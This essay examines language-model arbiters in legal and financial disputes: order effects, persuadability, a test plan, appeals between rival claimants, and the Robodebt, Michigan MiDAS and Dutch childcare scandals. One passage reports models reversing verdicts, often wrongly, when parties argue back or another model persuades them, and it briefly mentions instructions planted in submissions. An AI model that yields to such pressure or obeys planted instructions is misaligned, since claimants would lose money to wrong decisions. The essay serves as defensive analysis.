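Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed GPT-5 nano's decision more than half the time, and the model usually changed its answer when given only the argument against its first one. By the first two columns alone, it still seems the hardest model to persuade, probably because it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, which left skilled advocates with little advantage. An institution that measured only persuadability might choose this model in the mistaken belief that it was independent.

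Changing the order of the arguments also affected the better models, altering 11 to 18 per cent of the decisions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1. Their decisions generally varied less when they had no arguments to read. These models did not consistently favour the first or second party, so counting only wins by position would have missed the problem. Running every case in both orders would reveal it, and the arbiter could refer a case to a person if the two results differ.

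It is less clear whether the judges responded to legal content or to style. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones if content mattered. Advocates with the summary won more often than the same model without it in all eight match-ups, but most of the advantages were small, with win rates from about 51 to 68 per cent. Better legal points helped, but they do not seem to fully explain the results.

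Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judges did. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their opinions are a rough guide at best. Some judges also had preferences that would be easy to exploit. The Qwen models favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

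Suttle and Lillis do not say how persuadable a judge should be, and they have not run the test on human judges. A skilled barrister presumably also wins more than half of close cases. The figures are most useful for comparing models and for showing how much a claimant without a good advocate could lose.

Another danger is that a party may change a model's decision by arguing with it after it has answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 per cent of trials when a new prompt contained only the opposing argument, but in 55 per cent when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. In *Jagged Judges*, models changed 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts after trivial changes such as adding random characters to the prompt. They changed 25 to 71 per cent after repeated scripted objections and 62 to 91 per cent when another model tried to persuade them. Where the right answer was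 known, the changes were mostly for the worse. The test items were deliberately difficult and were not legal disputes, but an arbiter should still collect both sides' arguments before the model decides, and should not let a party debate the result with it. Submissions may also contain instructions to the model, which it should treat as evidence and never obey.

### A test plan

The legal decisions in these experiments had two possible outcomes, and none involved dividing a sum among three people. Institutions that divide money will have to test models on their own cases and record how many dollars move as well as who wins. Before seeing any results, they should decide which ones would rule a model out. They should also keep some of the cases secret from the model's supplier.

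1. **Check the rule.** Run at least 100 cases with known answers, including old versions of the rules and exceptions to exceptions, and score each type separately. Even if the model makes no mistakes in 100 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent.
2. **Repeat the runs.** Submit each case 20 times without changing anything. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, five runs would miss this 59 per cent of the time, and 20 runs would miss it 12 per cent of the time.
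3. **Swap the names and the order.** Exchange the parties' names, then list the parties and their arguments in every possible order, which means six orders for Ruth, Omar and Lena. Change irrelevant facts in the same way. Compare the differences with the variation between identical runs, because some results would have changed anyway.
4. **Make the arguments unequal.** Give one side a strong submission and the other a weak one, then reverse them, and calculate *p*. To separate content from style, have someone rewrite the weak submission in better prose without adding any points, and run the cases again.
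5. **Rerun old cases after each update.** beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* advises courts to find out when a supplier changes a model and to test it regularly on real court questions. The institution should compare the old and new versions before switching and count the changes in each direction. At Lemon, 88 of the 99 results stayed the same, but the number of consumers who won fell from 14 to five.

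## Reasons, challenge and appeal

Even a model that passes every test can get a real case wrong. If Omar lent the firm $20,000 but the arbiter decides that he didn't, he loses at least $15,000. He needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed.

### What a claimant needs

To challenge the decision effectively, Omar needs:

- notice of the decision and of the model's part in it, sent somewhere he will see it
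- the facts the arbiter relied on and the rule it applied, in enough detail to repeat the calculation
- reasons that match how the arbiter reached the result
- enough time to find old bank records
- help from someone who knows the process, if he can't afford a lawyer
- a reviewer who can consider new evidence and change the result.

The reasons are the hardest part of a language model's decision to get right, but a reviewer can test them by changing a fact and running the case again. If the stated reason for Omar's loss is that no bank record shows $20,000 leaving his savings, the reviewer can add an invented record to a copy of the file. If Omar still loses, the missing record was probably not the real reason, or at least not the only one. The reviewer can run this test only if the operator has kept the submissions, the instructions and the exact version of the model.

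The reasons should also state who had to prove what. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that judges have to decide even when the evidence is too weak to show what happened, and that they use rules on the burden of proof to do so. A model that decides on weak evidence without applying those rules leaves out an important protection. Giving it more legal texts won't help much with weak evidence, since no statute records whether Omar made a payment last winter. If he lost only because he had the burden of proof, the reasons should include that, because one more document might win him the appeal.

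Omar is disputing a fact, so his reviewer must be willing to look at new evidence. Lena argues that her van counts as capital, which is a dispute about how the arbiter applied the rule. Her reviewer needs to read the agreement afresh instead of checking the model's arithmetic. If she wins, other people who signed the same template may have grounds to appeal too.

Lena is challenging the rule itself when she argues that hours should count for more than capital. A reviewer who has to apply the agreement can't help her. She would need her partners' consent to change it, or a court with grounds to set it aside. When an institution has written the rule, claimants need a way to reach the people who can rewrite it. Otherwise, the institution may keep asking them for more documents when they object to the formula.

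### When one claimant's appeal costs the others

Raising one person's share of a fund takes money from the others, much as moving someone up a queue moves others down. Suppose the bakery's administrator divides $200,000 in proportion to debts of $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, and the miller then proves on appeal that the bakery owed it $200,000:

| | Before the appeal | After the appeal | Change |
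|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | $33,333 | $57,143 | +$23,810 |
| Landlord | $66,667 | $57,143 | −$9,524 |
| Bank | $100,000 | $85,714 | −$14,286 |

The landlord and the bank lose money although nobody has found anything wrong with their claims, so they should hear about the appeal and have a chance to answer it first.

A successful appeal can correct a mistake and still make the division worse. Suppose the arbiter wrongly halved every debt, and the bakery actually owed the miller $200,000, the landlord $400,000 and the bank $600,000. The original shares are right, because all three claims shrank by the same proportion. If only the bank appeals and has its claim restored to $600,000, it receives $133,333, leaving $22,222 for the miller and $44,444 for the landlord. A reviewer who finds an error in one claim should therefore check the others for the same error before moving any money.

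During an appeal, the arbiter can protect everyone by paying each claimant the least they could end up with and holding the rest in reserve. While the miller's appeal is pending, the arbiter would pay out $33,333, $57,143 and $85,714 and hold $23,810. If the catering partners were still appealing over the loan and the van, Ruth could receive $60,000 and Omar $24,000 at once, with $36,000 held. If a division by hours were also still possible, Ruth could safely receive only $20,000, and the reserve would grow to $76,000. Challenges to a rule can tie up much more money than challenges to a fact. They also give a claimant who can wait for the money some power over one who can't.

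With provisional payments, everyone gets their original share now and promises to return any excess. This helps people with urgent bills, but the miller may win and still be unable to collect if the landlord has already spent the $9,524. A bank can repay easily, but a former employee who has spent the money on rent may not be able to.

A joint hearing includes the people who stand to lose if a challenge succeeds. If the miller argues only against the arbiter, nobody present loses money when the arbiter gives way. The landlord and the bank have a reason to check the miller's invoices, and the reviewer can settle every dispute and recalculate once. But the landlord may decide that $9,524 isn't worth a lawyer, especially if the bank will probably check the invoices anyway. In a fund with hundreds of small claimants, the arbiter might have to pay someone to represent them.

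Appeal deadlines let the arbiter release the money held in reserve and protect people from having to repay money years later. They most disadvantage people who learn of the decision late, so each claimant's time to appeal should start when they receive the decision. For most funds, it would be sensible to set one appeal period for everyone, hear the appeals together, and keep a reserve until the hearing ends, with provisional payments for people in urgent need.

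None of this works well for a flat or a liver. Suppose X has moved into a flat, and Y then proves that the housing office miscounted Y's points. The office can't decently evict X. It can offer Y the next similar flat, but someone else was waiting for that one. Applicants should therefore be able to see and correct their scores before a flat or liver becomes available.

### Robodebt

The best evidence of what happens when people can't challenge decisions comes from benefit systems, where each person's dispute is with the state rather than with other claimants. From 2015 to 2020, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to try to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income.

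The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt took the total pay that an employer had reported to the tax office for a period and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. Suppose a casual worker earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then spent 13 fortnights on unemployment benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaging would give A$500 for every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rate), the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits and claim a debt of A$2,600 from someone who owed nothing.

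Recipients had to prove the system wrong. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), this could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could expect most debts to be raised against people who had not responded. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty.

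The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) puts the total at 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. Terry Carney, a law professor who had heard some of the appeals, says only 0.05 per cent of these debts reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn them.

People who appealed often won, but their victories helped almost nobody else. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports 431 tribunal decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Carney ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful. The tribunal held these first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. The department never appealed its defeats to the second level, where the tribunal usually published its decisions. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would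 put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The department therefore treated hundreds of findings against its rule as if each concerned only one person's debt. Only a court case ended this. The government cancelled the debt in the first test case shortly before the hearing. It also cancelled the debt in the second but refused to pay interest on money it had already collected, so that case went ahead in November 2019 and the court ruled the scheme invalid.

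In the first settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. People who choose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments will not start until mid-2028. RNZ (2025) puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

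The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also said officials should generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it. Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and report recurring problems to ministers. It can also compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou, the judge who headed the old tribunal, thinks these and related powers would have stopped Robodebt, though he concedes the department could still have avoided a ruling by the new tribunal's senior panel.

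### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system that accused people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. It averaged each person's wages over a three-month quarter, so someone who truthfully reported no income for part of the quarter could appear to have lied.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the claimants' allegations. MiDAS sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why they were under suspicion, and treated anyone who failed to answer within ten days as guilty. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the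 finding only after the deadline, some only when the government seized their tax refunds.

The best-known figure for the error rate is 93 per cent. It comes from an official review of 22,427 of the computer's findings, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016, prompting a member of Congress to demand a review of every case. The final results appear in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

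| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the cases the agency reversed, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to return the overpayment, but not pay the penalty. Averaging was involved in 72 per cent of the reversals covered by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier progress report on cases with some staff involvement.

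The Michigan scandal came out partly because people who challenged the fraud findings against them had lawyers who asked for the evidence. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that neither the agency nor the state could produce any. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) summarises a federal appeal ruling that people already had a clearly established right to a hearing before the state cut off their benefits or took their tax refunds. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

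The agency refunded more than $20.8 million after its reviews. A class action brought another $20 million for about 3,200 people, an average of $6,250 before any legal fees. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the case took nearly nine years. Some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt by then.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a provisional childcare allowance in advance and checked afterwards, sometimes five years later, whether they were entitled to it. The state handled recovering the money very badly.

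*Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020) describes how Dutch officials checked childcare allowances and reclaimed money from parents. A self-learning model picked out suspicious applications for officials to check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Separately, officials investigating childcare organisations for fraud stopped payments to whole groups of parents before examining individual cases. If they found an error, they could set a parent's allowance to zero, so a parent who had received €12,000 and failed to pay €200 of their own contribution could have to return all €12,000. When officials suspected intent or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 monthly instalments, or €500 a month in this example.

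Parents had to prove that they deserved the money. The authority, Toeslagen, now admits in its *Compensation scheme* that it assumed from the start that parents probably weren't entitled to the allowance and gave them little or no opportunity to show otherwise.

The model was only partly to blame. It affected whom officials checked, but people stopped the payments and interpreted the law to require full repayment. Parliament had considered a hardship clause when it created the system but left it out. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so before then a parent could receive a perfect explanation and a human hearing and still lose because of the rule itself.

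The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, journalists at RTL brought the scandal to wide attention in 2018, and a parliamentary inquiry followed in 2020. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

Compensation created the opposite error, paying people who had not been harmed. Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme* promised every affected parent €30,000 quickly, with more for those who had lost more. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and 33,335 had passed a light check, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported that an investigation by the newspaper NRC had found at least 20,000 recipients were not victims. At €30,000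 each, they received at least €600 million. The number of people the state compensated is therefore a poor guide to how many it harmed.

### From the state to rival claimants

A state that has taken too much can pay people back from taxes, and the Dutch state could choose to overpay thousands of people so that real victims would not have to wait. The bakery's administrator can't do this, because anything extra for the miller reduces what the landlord and the bank receive. An arbiter also has no safe way to treat doubtful cases. A benefits office can choose not to collect a debt it is unsure about, but an arbiter that is unsure about Omar's loan has to leave either him or his partners with less.

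Rivals have one advantage over the people affected in Australia and Michigan, where the side that gained from the error also held the records and ran the system. Ruth doesn't control the arbiter, and she and Omar have equal reason to look for errors in the other's favour. This protection disappears if one party runs the arbiter or if some claimants never take part.

The greatest danger that carries over is treating silence as an admission. An arbiter that reduces a claim to zero when the claimant doesn't answer a message will transfer money from people who missed the message to people who saw it. If a claimant is silent, the arbiter should try a second way of reaching them and, if that fails, decide on the evidence it has.

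A low number of appeals is also weak evidence that decisions are good. In Michigan, people had appealed only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7 per cent, but the agency later reversed about 70 per cent of the cases that nobody had appealed. Success rates on appeal can mislead too, because only some people choose to appeal and they often bring new facts. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges changed 41 per cent of all the agency decisions they reviewed, but these included many ordinary disputes, so the figure is weak evidence about MiDAS.

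An arbiter's operator should therefore review a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged. If 10 out of 200 are wrong, the error rate is probably between 2 and 9 per cent. When a reviewer finds a fault that could affect other cases, the operator should correct those cases without waiting for the people affected to appeal, and publish the ruling with private details removed.

### The law in late 2026

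In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Only individuals have this right, so Omar could use it but the bakery's bank could not.

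Having a person sign a decision may not be enough to show that it wasn't "solely" automated. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a company whose model proposes a division that an official nearly always accepts, though the case was only about credit.

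In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, and would also be useful to Omar. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. This matters when people have competing claims, because an explanation of Omar's share may depend on Ruth's finances.

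The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk both systems for courts and dispute resolution and systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such decisions the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for these two categories. Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act but depends on the high-risk classification, so claimants would be unwise to rely on it before then.

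The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make significant decisions without a human. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, which could affect a division that took Omar's medical debts into account. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a person's signature alone should not be enough to avoid these duties.

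### Is the human reviewer any good?

These laws are based on the assumption that a human reviewer will catch a machine's mistakes. Michigan's results give that assumption limited support. Findings that an investigator had handled were wrong less often than those the computer had made alone, but still wrong nearly half the time. The investigators may have prevented many errors, or the agency may have sent them the stronger cases.

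*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites research suggesting that reviewers can defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, or make an accurate system less accurate by intervening. The evidence for such deference, known as automation bias, is mixed. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

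Whether review helps also depends on how many decisions were wrong to begin with. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of wrong decisions but mistakenly overturns 4 per cent of right ones:

| | Wrong decisions before review | Corrected | Newly wrong | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary cases | 5 | 3 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 100 appeals | 40 | 24 | 2.4 | 18.4 |

The same reviewer makes the ordinary cases slightly worse and the appeals much better. These figures are invented, but they suggest that if an institution has an accurate model, its reviewers should spend most of their time on appeals and doubtful cases instead of skimming everything.

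The reviewer should also read the file and write down a provisional answer before seeing the model's. This takes more work than checking the model's draft, but it gives the claimant an independent second opinion. The institution can then record how often the two answers differ and which one withstands further scrutiny.

Nevada's employment agency uses a Google-run AI tool in appeals over unemployment benefits. The Nevada Independent's opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* says that the tool reviews the hearing transcript, applies state law and drafts the ruling, and that claimants may not know about it and can't opt out. The same publication's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch and that a human has to verify the output.

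Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reports the state's 2024 estimate that a ruling would take five minutes instead of three hours. People who have waited months for a decision would benefit greatly if this worked. But a one-hour hearing produces about 9,000 words of transcript, which takes more than half an hour to read. An official who held the hearing might remember enough to spot a serious mistake in five minutes, but could not check the draft against the record in that time.

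The model was meant to look up Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeal decisions, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. This should reduce invented law, but gaps in the collection would still limit the results. In Australia, a model that searched only published decisions would have missed the 431 unpublished rulings against income averaging.

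### Do people want an appeal or a correct decision?

If people value appeals only because they correct errors, a sufficiently accurate arbiter could operate without them. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with 1,919 American job seekers. Each person chose eight times which of two imaginary hiring systems they would rather face. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what safeguards applicants had, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.

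| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| 10% wrongly rejected instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
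| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of good applicants, even though an appeal can correct far more mistakes at the higher rate. The researchers' test ruled out a difference of more than three percentage points. The advantage of having a human involved did not grow with the error rate either. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows them respect.

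There are other explanations. People might doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. They may also not have thought much about how errors get corrected. When AI screens applicants first, no human sees the people it rejects. Yet participants preferred having a human decide on everyone by only three points, and this preference did not grow with the error rate.

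Because human involvement is popular, institutions also have a reason to offer it without making it thorough. A person who approves every draft in five minutes might win many people's consent without correcting many mistakes. Participants learned that a safeguard existed but not how well it worked.

The experiment also presented every safeguard as having no drawbacks. In real hiring, a rejected applicant who wins an appeal may get the job that another person had expected, and an appeal over the division of a fund can likewise reduce someone else's share. A useful next step would be to tell participants that their rivals can appeal too, and see whether they still want the system to allow appeals.
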